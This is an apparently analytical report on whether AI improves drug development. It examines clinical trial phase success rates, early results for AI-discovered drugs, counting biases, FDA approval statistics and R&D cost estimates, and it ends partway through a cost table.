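More than nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never win approval. To see where they fail, analysts calculate the phase success rate, the share of programmes finishing a trial phase that go on to the next stage. Multiplying the rates for the three phases and the regulator's review gives the end-to-end success rate, the share of programmes entering Phase I that win approval.

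### Baseline rates

The most widely quoted rates come from a study of 2011–2020 by the US biotechnology trade group BIO and its partners. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) updates them with 10,954 programmes from 2014–2023.

| Stage | 2011–2020 | 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 52.0% | 47.3% |
| Phase II | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| Phase III | 57.8% | 55.0% |
| Review | 90.6% | 91.8% |
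| End to end | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Phase II has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works. Earlier studies in the same series reported end-to-end success rates of 10.4% in 2014 and 9.6% in 2016, so the baseline has been falling. An AI programme that looks ordinary against an old baseline may therefore look good against a newer one.

The Phase I success rate fell the most, from more than 75% in 2006–08 to less than 40% in 2021–23. Chancellor explains that Phase I used to be mainly a safety check in healthy volunteers. Companies now often enrol patients and look for early signs of benefit, so they can drop weak drugs before paying for larger trials. A low Phase I rate can therefore reflect good judgement, and a company can raise its rate just by letting weak drugs through.

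Success rates also vary by disease. According to Chancellor, 17.0% of skin drugs that enter Phase I win approval, compared with 4.5% of respiratory drugs. When they entered Phase I, zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, was therefore almost four times as likely to win approval as rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring.

Even for a single disease area, the baseline success rate depends on the data used. Chancellor gives 4.7% for cancer drugs, while *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* (Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues, 2026) gives 4.1%. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) warn that many estimates rely on fairly small databases curated by the drug industry, which may leave out some kinds of programme. They instead used records on more than 21,000 compounds and got several results that differed from earlier ones.

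A higher success rate isn't always better for patients. Chancellor notes that if companies only started programmes that were likely to succeed, they would develop nothing but close copies of existing drugs. AI could lower the success rate and still do a lot of good if it encouraged companies to work on diseases that are harder to treat.

### What a higher Phase I rate is worth

If the Phase I success rate rose from 52% to 75%, the end-to-end rate would rise from 7.9% to about 11%, using BIO's figures for the later stages. This assumes that the extra drugs passing Phase I are as likely to succeed in later stages as the others. The table shows outcomes for 1,000 programmes with and without that assumption.

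| | Pass Phase I | Pass Phase II | Pass Phase III | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 520 | 150 | 87 | 79 |
| Phase I rate of 75%, extra drugs do as well as the rest | 750 | 217 | 125 | 114 |
| Phase I rate of 75%, extra drugs all fail in Phase II | 750 | 150 | 87 | 79 |

In the last row, companies run 230 more Phase II trials and gain nothing. This would waste about $3 billion at an average cost of $13 million per trial, a figure from Santoro's (2026) article on AI drug investment. The problem would show up as a fall in the Phase II rate from 29% to 20%. A Phase I rate is therefore hard to interpret without the Phase II rate for the same group of drugs.

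Each percentage point gained in Phase II raises the end-to-end success rate more than a point gained in Phase I. If the Phase II rate rose from 28.9% to 40% and nothing else changed, the end-to-end rate would also reach about 11%, so an 11-point gain in Phase II has almost the same effect as a 23-point gain in Phase I.

Phase II success rates can differ substantially between groups of programmes. Singhera and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer drugs from 2011–2020 in which 46.3% passed Phase II when researchers selected patients by a biomarker, a measurable sign such as a mutation in the tumour, compared with 28.3% when they did not. Drugs with a known biomarker may also have been better understood in other ways, so patient selection may not account for the whole difference.

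### The first count of AI-discovered drugs

In 2024, Jayatunga and colleagues published the first analysis of how AI-discovered drugs perform in clinical trials in the journal *Drug Discovery Today*. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* (Lopes, Coletti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the analysis covered 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015, from more than 100 companies built around AI. About half were for cancer. They included new small molecules, antibodies and vaccines, as well as drugs for targets that AI had found and existing drugs for which AI had found a new use.

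By December 2023, 24 of the drugs had completed Phase I and 21 had succeeded (88%). Ten had completed Phase II and four had succeeded (40%). The 95% confidence intervals are about 69–96% for Phase I and 17–69% for Phase II.

Chance is an unlikely explanation for the Phase I result. If the true rate were 52%, 21 or more successes out of 24 would occur in about one in 3,500 samples. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that Jayatunga and colleagues compared their result with a historical range of 40–65%. Even at 65%, a result this good would occur in about one in 75 samples.

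The Phase II result could easily be due to chance. If AI-discovered drugs succeed at the ordinary rate of 28.9%, about a third of ten-drug samples would contain at least four successes. The interval for the success rate also extends from well below the industry's rate to more than double it.

Writers have still drawn opposite conclusions from the 40%. Santoro describes it as the industry's ordinary rate. BioSpace reports that the financial data company PitchBook gave the same figure for AI companies and called it better than the industry average of 29%. PitchBook's baseline is closer to recent figures, but ten results are too few to support either conclusion.

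Santoro also reports an estimate by Boston Consulting Group, where the analysis was done, that an AI-designed drug has a 9–18% chance of getting from Phase I to the market, compared with 5–10% historically. The estimate assumes that AI-designed drugs succeed in Phase III at the usual rate, and it depends heavily on the Phase II rate. Combining an 88% Phase I rate with BIO's rates for Phase III and review gives an overall success rate of 8% if the Phase II rate is 17%, and 32% if it is 69%. The trial results so far are therefore consistent with anything from no overall improvement to a fourfold one.

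### What counted as a success

*A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* notes that much of the outcome data came from companies' own disclosures instead of independent registries. A company may announce that its drug was safe in Phase I and then never start Phase II. That drug would count as a failure in BIO's series, where success means moving to the next phase. If an analyst counts the announcement as a success, AI drugs will look better than the baseline even if they advance no more often.

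Repurposed drugs may also inflate the Phase I success rate, because doctors usually know much about their safety from earlier use in people. They made up most of the AI-discovered drugs in trials before 2020, so they may also make up a large share of the 24 that had finished Phase I by 2023. If 8 of the 24 were repurposed and all 8 passed, then 13 of the other 16 (81%) passed, with an interval of about 57–93%, which overlaps the historical range. Counting only newly designed molecules would be a much fairer test of whether AI can design safe ones.

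### IQVIA's comparison among small companies

IQVIA's 2026 comparison of AI-enabled and other programmes at small companies is more convincing because both groups come from the same period. *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives a Phase I success rate of 75% for the AI-enabled programmes over the latest three years and calls their advantage over the others "substantial". The two groups had similar success rates in Phase II, so there is no sign that the AI-enabled programmes were merely failing later. Too few had finished Phase III to compare.

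Roland describes the AI group as "relatively small". The IQVIA Institute sells the full report under licence, and its public summaries give neither the number of programmes nor the success rate of the comparison group. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how precise the 75% is.

| Programmes finishing Phase I | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 53–89% |
| 40 | 30 | 60–86% |
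| 100 | 75 | 66–82% |

If the comparison group's success rate was about 40%, close to Chancellor's latest figure for the whole industry, as few as 20 AI programmes would be enough to show a difference, but 100 might be needed if it was 60%. IQVIA could settle this by publishing how many programmes in each group finished Phase I and how many of them succeeded.

When few AI programmes have finished Phase II, a success rate similar to that of other programmes is also weak evidence that AI made no difference. If 9 of 30 AI programmes succeeded, the rate would be 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 48%. AI could have considerably raised or lowered the chance of Phase II success without IQVIA being able to detect it.

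IQVIA's result supports Jayatunga and colleagues' finding, but the two may not be fully independent, because AI-discovered drugs that finished Phase I in 2023 could appear in both analyses. Roland also notes that industry-wide success rates did not change from 2024 to 2025, as would be expected if AI-enabled programmes are still a small part of the industry.

### Better molecules or easier targets

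The usual explanation for a better Phase I rate and an ordinary Phase II rate is that AI designs better molecules but doesn't yet choose better targets. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026) argues that Phase I mainly tests the molecule, including how the body handles it and whether it is toxic, while Phase II tests the idea about the disease. Santoro adds that molecular design follows known physical rules and has huge amounts of data to learn from. Data about what causes disease are sparse and noisy, and nobody knows most of the rules.

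Other evidence supports the view that success in Phase II depends heavily on the drug's target. Singhera and colleagues describe inClinico, software that predicts whether a drug will get from Phase II to Phase III. Its developers trained it on more than 55,000 trials and measured its accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.84 using only information about the target, but 0.58 using the trial's design. The software could have learned to favour areas where drugs had already succeeded, so the scores don't prove that its predictions reflect the biology of disease. But they suggest that two groups of drugs with different targets will have quite different Phase II success rates even if their developers are equally skilled.

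Bender and others object that AI programmes tend to pursue well-understood biology and might have passed Phase I more often even without AI, an objection Singhera and colleagues also report. If earlier drugs acted on the same target, a company already knows many of the likely side effects and roughly how much of the target it is safe to block. *Drug target assessments* notes that the odds of approval are lowest for drugs that use a new mechanism against a target no earlier drug has acted on.

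AI programmes seem to favour familiar targets. In IQVIA's group, the most common use of AI was to design a molecule for a known target. *Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes the large number of AI cancer programmes mainly to the data available on kinases, the family of enzymes that includes rentosertib's target. It warns against treating such programmes as evidence that AI improves clinical success.

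A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of targets could affect success rates. The example assumes that drugs for known targets succeed 70% of the time in Phase I and 40% in Phase II, that drugs for new targets succeed 45% and 20% of the time, and that AI doesn't change any of these rates.

| | AI programmes | Other programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Known targets | 80 | 40 |
| New targets | 20 | 60 |
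| Pass Phase I | 65 of 100 (65%) | 55 of 100 (55%) |
| Pass Phase II | 24 of 65 (37%) | 17 of 55 (30%) |

In this example, the AI programmes have a Phase I success rate 10 points higher even though AI contributes nothing. But they also do better in Phase II, where IQVIA found no advantage for AI programmes. Either the AI programmes in IQVIA's data did not have much easier targets than the others, or they had easier targets but did slightly worse in Phase II than those targets would predict, or the groups were too small to show the difference. Easy targets therefore explain the Phase I result on its own better than they explain both results together.

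The mix of diseases may have lowered the AI programmes' success rate. Cancer drugs made up about half of Jayatunga and colleagues' sample, a larger share than in the industry as a whole. Singhera and colleagues report that 64.7% of cancer drugs failed Phase I in 2017–2025, a success rate of 35.3%. A comparison with cancer programmes alone could make AI's advantage in Phase I look larger.

AI probably helps some drugs get through Phase I, but nobody has shown how much of the advantage would remain if the comparison programmes had similar targets. Comparing the reasons programmes fail would be a further test. If AI mainly improves molecules, AI programmes should stop less often than others because the drug is toxic or poorly absorbed, but about as often because it doesn't help patients.

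### Named setbacks

Several well-known AI drug programmes have failed because the drugs showed too little benefit. According to Szalay, Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, and the company restructured its pipeline. BenevolentAI's BEN-2293 missed its efficacy goals in April 2023, according to IntuitionLabs, and the company cut 180 jobs. These results fit the view that biology is harder for AI than chemistry.

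Software can help chemists avoid many known kinds of toxicity, but that doesn't make a new drug safe. Schrödinger, whose physics software helped to design zasocitinib, halted its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two treatment-related deaths, IntuitionLabs reports.

Other setbacks are harder to classify. Exscientia's DSP-1181 was the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials, in January 2020. Niazi (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* that development ended after Phase I even though the drug had a favourable safety profile. Whether it counts as a success depends on whether success means passing a safety test or moving to Phase II. Bilodeau notes that VRG50635, the ALS drug from Verge Genomics, also never got past an early trial. Early trials in patients can reveal that the biological hypothesis is wrong as well as that the molecule is unsafe, so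 a Phase I failure doesn't always mean a bad molecule.

These cases provide almost no information about the overall success rate. Even if AI doubled Phase II success from 30% to 60%, four in ten drugs would still fail at that stage, and the best-known companies would still have well-publicised failures.

### Stops for business reasons

Companies often stop developing a drug for reasons that have little to do with how well it works. They may run out of money, merge with another company or decide that a competitor is too far ahead. A success rate that counts these stops as failures partly measures the industry's finances.

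A recent study in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* suggests that these stops have become more common. Bowling and colleagues examined 3,180 Phase II and Phase III trials that ended early between 2013 and 2023. Epistemic AI (2026), which employs Bowling and whose software the study used, announced in January that the share of Phase II and Phase III trials ending early had doubled from 11% to 22%. Business and strategic reasons accounted for most of the increase and overtook lack of efficacy as the leading cause. Stops for safety or operational reasons remained fairly stable.

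The company's announcement misleadingly calls these early endings the leading cause of "trial failures". The study shows that business reasons are now the most common reason for stopping a trial early, but it leaves out the many drugs that fail in trials that run to completion and show no benefit. A company can also end one trial early and continue to develop the drug in another, so an early stop doesn't always mean the drug failed. Most trials still finish. Citeline (2026) counts 4,364 industry trials completed in 2025 and 1,002 terminated.

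The stated reasons for stopping a trial are not always reliable either. According to EMBL, a European research laboratory, the US trial registry lets companies describe the reason in their own words. EMBL researchers used machine learning to sort these explanations for 28,842 stopped trials. Clinical Trials Arena reports that 24.1% of trials terminated between 2010 and 2021 had no specific reason listed.

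Even an honest explanation for stopping a drug can combine business and scientific reasons. Szalay reports that Exscientia stopped a drug that blocks the A2A receptor after a competitor's data suggested limited effectiveness. Exscientia's own trial had not failed, but the company had learned that the mechanism might not work. An analyst could reasonably record this as a business decision or as a failure of the target.

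Counting or excluding programmes stopped for business reasons can change a success rate by as much as a useful AI tool might. Suppose that of 100 programmes reaching the end of Phase II, 30 advance, 50 stop because of poor results and 20 stop for business reasons. The success rate is 30% if the analyst counts the business stops and 38% (30 out of 80) if the analyst leaves them out. An analysis that leaves them out for AI programmes but compares the result with BIO's baseline, which includes them, would therefore show an improvement of about 8 points even if AI had made no difference.

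Excluding drugs that companies dropped for business reasons can still bias the comparison, because companies rarely drop their most promising drugs when money is short. The best approach is to report success rates with and without these drugs, apply the same rules to AI and non-AI programmes, and have someone who doesn't know which drugs used AI classify why each one was dropped. If AI programmes do better on both measures, business decisions are unlikely to explain the result.

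### Programmes without a final result

Recent success rates are often too high because successes become visible sooner than failures. A success is visible when the next trial starts, but a company may never announce that it has given up on a drug. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* therefore counts a drug as a commercial failure if there has been no further development for at least two years. This rule is sensible, but it means some failures are counted two years late.

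Suppose 100 programmes finish Phase I in 2024, and 50 of them start Phase II within a year. The other 50 fail, but companies announce only 20 of these failures. At the end of 2025, an analyst counts 50 successes and 20 failures, a success rate of 71%. The rate falls to 50% when the analyst later adds the 30 unannounced failures.

AI programmes are especially prone to this error because so many are recent. IQVIA's comparison reduces it by using the same three years for both groups, but small AI companies may still be quicker to publicise successes, or slower to admit failures, than other small companies. A very early count may instead contain too many failures, because a serious safety problem can end a trial within weeks, while a successful trial runs to its planned end.

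Analysts can avoid much of the problem by using a cohort measure and waiting until nearly all the programmes in the cohort have either advanced or shown no activity for two years. For Phase I, programmes starting in 2022 are about the latest that can give a reliable success rate by the end of 2026. Analysts should also decide in advance how to count trials that combine two phases. *Clinical Trial Risk in Hepatitis C* counts a combined Phase I/II trial as Phase II, so a drug that fails in such a trial for safety reasons lowers the Phase II rate and leaves the Phase I rate unchanged.

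### How many programmes are needed

An increase in Phase II success from 30% to 40% would be very valuable, but detecting it takes far more programmes than have finished. The standard formula for the number needed in each of two equal groups is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² ÷ (b − a)²,

where a and b are the two success rates and p is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when AI has no effect. The 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. With rates of 30% and 40%, the formula gives about 356 programmes per group, or 712 in total.

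| Change in success rate | Programmes needed in each group |
|---|---|
| Phase I, 52% to 75% | 68 |
| Phase II, 30% to 60% | 42 |
| Phase II, 30% to 50% | 93 |
| Phase II, 30% to 40% | 356 |
| End to end, 7.9% to 11.4% | About 1,100 |

The last row shows how much the end-to-end success rate would improve if Phase I success rose to 75%. Confirming that improvement takes about 16 times as many programmes as confirming the rise in Phase I success, and the results arrive years later.

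Ordinary programmes are plentiful, so analysts can use a very large comparison group, which reduces the number of AI programmes they need. If they knew for certain that comparable programmes without AI succeeded 30% of the time, they would need about 172 AI programmes to detect a rise to 40%. The analysis presented to cancer specialists in 2026 found eight AI-enabled drugs that had completed Phase II. Even if all 117 drugs on its list eventually completed Phase II, that would be too few.

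Jayatunga and colleagues had ten programmes. In a sample that size, at least seven would have to succeed for the result to be clearly better than a 30% baseline. AI would have to raise the true success rate to about 76% to give an 80% chance of seven or more successes. If the true rate were 40%, the few samples that reached seven would make AI look far better than it is. Early reports of large Phase II improvements therefore deserve caution.

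The same 2026 analysis found 60 AI-enabled drugs that had completed Phase I, almost enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 52% to 75%. If the researchers published each drug's outcome, target, disease and date, others could compare these drugs with similar ones developed without any known use of AI. That could show within months whether the Phase I advantage remains, while a similar comparison for Phase II is likely to take years.

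## Counting approvals and launches

Approvals are much closer to what patients care about than Phase I results, because doctors can start prescribing a drug once a regulator approves it. They are also public and dated, and companies can't easily inflate them. But they are a poor early test of AI because they are few, vary a lot from year to year, and come about ten years after the discovery work.

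### What the counts include

The best-known count is the FDA's annual list of novel drugs. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) lists 46 for 2025, but covers only the centre that reviews most medicines. Adding products from the centre that reviews vaccines, blood products, and cell and gene therapies brings the total to 58. The main centre approved 123 products in all, including new forms of old drugs. Lanier (2026) uses an even wider definition in *US FDA caps 2025 with December high of 27 drug approvals* and counts 226.

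A drug on the FDA's list isn't always a new treatment in the everyday sense. The 2025 list includes Keytruda Qlex, a version of Keytruda, a cancer drug that had already been on sale for years. It combines the same antibody with a new enzyme that lets patients take it as an injection under the skin. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* includes three substances that doctors use in scans.

IQVIA counts the novel active substances that companies launch worldwide. A drug sold abroad for years can still be novel to the FDA when it reaches the United States, but IQVIA counts it only at its first launch.

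Neither count includes new uses of old drugs. The FDA's annual report has 32 entries on new uses approved in 2025, such as the obesity drug Wegovy for a serious liver disease, but the list is partial and the report gives no total. IQVIA's *Regulatory approval assessments in the EU and comparator countries* (2026) found that 33 of the 253 new drugs the FDA approved in 2021–2025 gained a further use within the same five years. That figure excludes drugs approved before 2021, such as Keytruda, which gain many of the new uses.

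This gap matters for measuring AI's effect because repurposing a drug can be quick. Baricitinib was approved for COVID-19 a little over two years after researchers used AI to identify it as a possible treatment, but the approval didn't add to the count of novel drugs.

### The recent series

| Year | FDA novel drugs | Launches worldwide (IQVIA) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 22 | – |
| 2017 | 46 | – |
| 2018 | 59 | – |
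| 2019 | 48 | – |
| 2020 | 53 | – |
| 2021 | 50 | – |
| 2022 | 37 | – |
| 2023 | 54 | 80 |
| 2024 | 50 | 65 |
| 2025 | 46 | 79 |
| 2026 | At least 49 by 24 November | – |

The FDA's list of approvals for 2026 had reached 46 by 9 October, as many as in all of 2025. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 23, 2026* (2026) reports two more, and The Priority Review had reported one other approval two weeks earlier, which makes at least 49. The private tracker Laafon had counted 57 by then. It may include other approvals from October and November, or use a looser definition.

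Approvals in 2026 are ahead of those in 2025. DCAT's *Small-Molecule Drugs & Product Innovation* (2025) counted 36 by 13 November 2025, compared with at least 47 by the same date in 2026. But projections from part of a year are unreliable. Van Arnum (2026), in *Mid-Year Review*, counted 24 approvals by 7 July, a pace of 47 a year, and by 9 October the pace had risen to 60 a year.

The worldwide figures for 2023 and 2024 come from IQVIA's announcement on Business Wire. The IQVIA Institute counts 388 launches for 2021–2025, including 19 COVID-19 vaccines and treatments. That total implies an average of 82 launches a year in 2021 and 2022, if IQVIA has not revised its figures for the later years. Based on the drugs now in late trials and past success rates, IQVIA expects 70 to 80 launches a year over the next five years, which would not be an increase.

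Of the 79 drugs launched in 2025, 30 were launched only in China. GlobalData's *China expanding industry* (2026) finds that over the past ten years only 19 drugs from Chinese companies, or 8%, won approval outside China. If most of the growth in worldwide launches comes from China, patients in other countries may see little of it for years. But an analyst who counts only US approvals could miss an early success for AI. Insilico is running rentosertib's Phase III trial in China, so the drug would probably win its first approval there.

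### Why totals disagree

Counts of new drugs differ even for the same country and the same five years. The FDA's lists for 2021–2025 add up to 237 drugs. IQVIA counts 253 FDA approvals, even though it excludes COVID-19 products and the class of drugs that includes imaging agents. Its total is higher probably because it includes products from another FDA centre. The IQVIA Institute counts 270 US launches, which can come in a later year than approval.

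IQVIA also gives two figures for worldwide launches in 2025, both published in the same month. The main report counts 79, while IQVIA (2026) estimates 73. The gap of six is as large as many of the yearly changes that commentators try to explain. Citeline, another data company with its own list, believes 2025 may have had the most first-time launches ever, according to Eisberg (2026) in *Pharma R&D*, whereas IQVIA's total was one below 2023's. Citeline also says China has overtaken the United States in bringing such drugs to market.

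Regulators' lists of new drugs overlap little. In 2021–2025, China's regulator approved 296 new drugs, the European Union's 231 and Canada's 171. IQVIA found that seven regulators had approved 647 different drugs between them, but only 4% had approval from all seven. Much of the gap is due to timing. According to IQVIA, Europe has also approved 77% of the drugs the FDA approved in 2021, but only 38% of those it approved in 2025, as one would expect when the newer drugs have had less time to win approval in Europe.

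An analyst can avoid most of these problems by using one source with one definition for the whole period.

### How large a rise would stand out

If approvals occur independently at a steady average rate, yearly totals follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. With an average of 50 approvals a year, the standard deviation is about 7, so 95% of years fall between about 36 and 64. A single year would need about 64 approvals, 28% above average, to stand out, and a total that high would still occur by chance about once every 30 years.

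Adding years together makes smaller percentage rises easier to detect. Five years at 50 a year give an expected total of 250 with a standard deviation of about 16, so a total of 281, a rise of about 12%, would stand out.

Real approvals may vary more than a Poisson distribution would. In a Poisson distribution, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the average. From 2016 to 2025, the FDA's annual totals averaged 46.5 and had a variance of 108, 2.3 times the average.

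| Years added together | Expected total | Rise needed, Poisson | Rise needed, 2.3 times the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 28% | 42% |
| 3 | 150 | 16% | 24% |
| 5 | 250 | 12% | 19% |
| 10 | 500 | 9% | 13% |

Almost all the extra variance comes from 2016, when the FDA approved only 22 drugs. Without that year the variance is 0.8 times the average, so the other nine years look like a Poisson count. Ten years of data are not enough to tell which column is right.

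We have good reason to expect extra variation, however, because approvals aren't independent. One advance in biology can lead to several drugs. In 2026 the FDA approved two drugs for fibrodysplasia ossificans progressiva, a very rare disease in which muscle turns to bone, within six weeks of each other. Small delays can also move drugs from one year to the next. Ten of the 46 approvals in 2025 came after 13 November, so a seven-week delay would have pushed them all into 2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, describes the agency as still short of staff after losing many people in 2025, which could cause such delays.

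The underlying approval rate also changes. The FDA puts the average since 2007 at 38 a year, which implies about 30 a year up to 2015, compared with 46.5 since. Approvals rose by more than half without AI-discovered drugs. A similar rise over the next decade would clearly exceed chance variation, but it would not be strong evidence that AI caused it.

The table is also slightly optimistic because it is based on knowing the old average exactly. If that average is estimated from only the previous five years, the threshold for the next five is a rise of about 18%. And even if AI raises average approvals by just enough to reach a threshold, the actual total will fall short about half the time.

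### How many approvals AI programmes could add

The widely quoted count of 173 AI programmes in trials is unreliable, but it is large enough to give a generous estimate of future approvals. If all 173 were just starting Phase I and succeeded at the industry's 2011–2020 rate of 7.9% from Phase I to approval, about 14 would be approved, or 1 to 2 a year over a decade. The United States alone approves about 50 new drugs a year.

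If AI doubles the success rate to 15.8%, the 173 programmes would produce about 27 approvals, still fewer than 3 a year. The extra 14 would be too few to notice in the national total, where even under the Poisson assumption an increase would be noticeable only if it reached about 44 approvals over ten years.

The estimate is too low for programmes that have passed Phase I, because they have a better chance of approval. It is too high if some of the 173 programmes test the same drug for different diseases, since only the drug's first approval counts as a novel drug approval. Some approvals will also come from other countries. None of these corrections is likely to raise the estimate from 1 or 2 approvals a year to 10.

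Not all 14 approvals are a gain from AI, because without it companies would have spent at least some of the money on other programmes. Those programmes would have produced approvals too if they had succeeded at the usual rate. AI adds to the total only if its programmes succeed more often, cost less or attract new money. Suppose 76 AI programmes replaced 76 ordinary ones every year and succeeded twice as often. They would yield 12 approvals a year instead of 6, raising the annual total from 50 to 56, which is just enough to stand out over five years.

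A fixed list of AI programmes, published in advance, would be much more informative than the national total. With 173 programmes and a success rate of 7.9%, there would usually be between 7 and 21 approvals. If the success rate doubled, there would usually be between 18 and 37. These ranges barely overlap, so once nearly all the programmes had finished, an analyst could probably tell a doubling from no improvement.

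### What a flat count would mean in 2026

The FDA's count for 2026 isn't flat, but it could easily have been, and AI sceptics would have cited a flat count. It would have been strong evidence only against a very large effect that had already reached the last stages of development. We could have learned almost nothing from it about discovery with recent AI, because most of the drugs entered trials years ago.

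A useful effect on late trials could also be hard to see in one year's approvals. If AI tools raised the Phase III success rate from 55% to 65%, approvals would increase from 50 to 59 a year. The FDA had 59 approvals in 2018, so a single year at that level would not be unusual. If the increase lasted five years, the total would have about an 80% chance of standing out from normal variation.

For the same reasons, the higher count in 2026 is not evidence that AI is working.

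### The first AI approval

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, the approval will get far more attention than it deserves as evidence. With 173 programmes in trials, at least one approval is almost certain under nearly any assumption about how much AI helps. At the industry's usual success rate, the chance that all 173 fail is less than one in a million. If AI made drugs half as likely to succeed, the chance of at least one approval would still be 99.9%. Even at a success rate of 1%, it would be 82%.

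A first approval is about equally likely whether AI helps or harms discovery, so it does little to show which is true. Its date isn't very informative either, because it depends on the fastest programme. A rejection would be equally weak evidence against AI.

The first approval will still show that a drug developed with these tools can meet a regulator's standards, though that is a narrow point. Ten approvals will be much more useful, provided analysts know how many programmes it took to get them.

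### Weighting approvals by benefit

A count treats every drug as equally valuable. The simplest correction is to count only first-in-class drugs. The FDA identified 20 of these among its 46 approvals in 2025, and the figure is available soon after each year ends. But a drug with a new mechanism may help patients much less than a later drug with a known one. Zasocitinib would not be counted, although it did better than Sotyktu, the first drug of its kind. Counting fewer drugs also makes the measure noisier. If the average is 20 a year, a single year's count must be 44% above it to stand out from the noise.

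Priority review is a better quick guide to benefit. The FDA grants it to drugs for serious conditions that would be a significant improvement in safety or effectiveness if approved, and 21 of the 46 had it. But the agency decides this before it has finished assessing the evidence, so priority review reflects expected benefit.

A more direct method is to use the size of the clinical benefit in trials. Health agencies in France and Germany already grade how much new drugs add to existing treatments. The Priority Review gives the main results for three drugs that the FDA approved in November 2026:

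| Drug | Main result |
|---|---|
| Asundexian, to prevent a further stroke | 26% lower risk of ischaemic stroke, the kind caused by a blocked artery, than on a placebo |
| Giredestrant, early breast cancer | 92.4% of patients alive without invasive cancer after three years, compared with 89.6% on standard treatment |
| Bezuclastinib, a rare tumour of the digestive tract | Median of 16.5 months before the cancer grew or the patient died, compared with 9.2 months, when added to an existing drug |

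Bezuclastinib has the largest relative effect, halving the rate at which patients got worse or died. But delaying tumour growth, preventing a cancer's return and preventing a stroke are different benefits, and no simple formula converts one into another. Relative effects can also mislead, because the number of patients helped depends on their starting risk. A 26% lower risk prevents 26 strokes per 1,000 patients if 10% would otherwise have one, but fewer than 3 if only 1% would.

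Some drugs have no measured clinical benefit when they reach the market. The FDA used accelerated approval for 11 of the 46 drugs it approved in 2025, and any grade of their benefit would be provisional until their later trials finish.

Healthy years gained put different benefits on one scale. Health economists call the unit a quality-adjusted life year. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with an illness that halves quality of life counts as 0.5. The total for a drug is

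healthy years gained = patients treated × healthy years gained per patient, compared with the best existing treatment.

Comparing each new drug with existing treatments keeps an analyst from counting the same benefit twice. In 2026 the FDA approved two new insulins for adults with type 2 diabetes. Each adds one to the approval count, but the second adds healthy years only if it works better than the first or reaches patients who would otherwise have gone without.

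Two years with the same number of approvals can have very different values on this measure. In the following hypothetical example, regulators approve 50 drugs in both years.

| Kind of drug | Patients treated | Healthy years per patient | Healthy years per drug | Number in year A | Number in year B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight improvement, common disease | 100,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 35 | 33 |
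| Large benefit, rare disease | 500 | 5 | 2,500 | 15 | 13 |
| Moderate benefit, common disease | 500,000 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 0 | 4 |

The drugs of year A provide 72,500 healthy years and those of year B provide 265,500, almost four times as many. Four drugs account for three-quarters of year B's total. If AI helped researchers find a few more drugs like those four, patients would gain many more healthy years, but the number of approvals would hardly change.

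But the total of healthy years depends heavily on luck, because a few drugs dominate it. If year B is typical and each kind of drug arrives at random, healthy years must rise by 74% in a single year, or by 33% over five years, to stand out from chance. A simple count of approvals must rise by 28% or 12%, respectively. Healthy years also take longer to measure, because nobody knows at approval how many patients will take a drug or how long they will stay on it. An analyst could publish an estimate in the year of approval and replace it five years later with one based on actual use, reporting the simple count alongside both.

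## Cost per new drug and research efficiency

Cost per new drug is the broadest measure of efficiency because it combines what research costs with how often it fails and how long it takes. AI could lower this cost by making laboratory work cheaper, raising success rates or bringing drugs to market sooner. But most companies don't publish what they spend on each drug, so researchers have to estimate it. The Century of Biology gives estimates ranging from $161 million to $4.54 billion per approved drug.

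### Direct spending, failures and capital

A full estimate includes three kinds of cost. Direct spending is what a company paid to develop a drug that won approval. The cost of failures is what companies spent on drugs that didn't. The cost of capital is the return investors gave up by putting their money into a drug for years instead of investing it elsewhere.

Wouters, McKee and Luyten, in *Estimated Research and Development Investment Needed to Bring a New Medicine*, combined all three for 63 drugs that the FDA approved between 2009 and 2018. They took each year's spending from company filings and divided it by the chance that a drug at that stage would win approval. They assumed that 13.8% of drugs entering Phase I succeed, so every $1 spent on Phase I of an approved drug counts as $7.25, of which $6.25 is for drugs that failed. They then added 10.5% for each year between the spending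 and the approval. For each stage,

full cost = (direct spending ÷ chance of approval) × (1 + r)^t,

where r is the yearly cost of capital and t is the number of years until approval.

Faster approval lowers a drug's full cost even if it saves no money directly. At a 10.5% annual cost of capital, $100 million spent ten years before approval counts as $271 million. If AI brought the approval forward by two years, the same spending would count as $222 million, or 18% less.

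Other studies used different data. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) used data on 106 drugs from ten large companies. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, examined 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* estimated costs from typical trial lengths, patient numbers and costs per patient. The table shows average costs in the prices each study used, and Deloitte's latest figure, which includes failures but apparently no cost of capital.

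| Source | Direct spending | With failures | With failures and cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* | $173 million | $516 million | $879 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | $369 million | – | $1,310 million |
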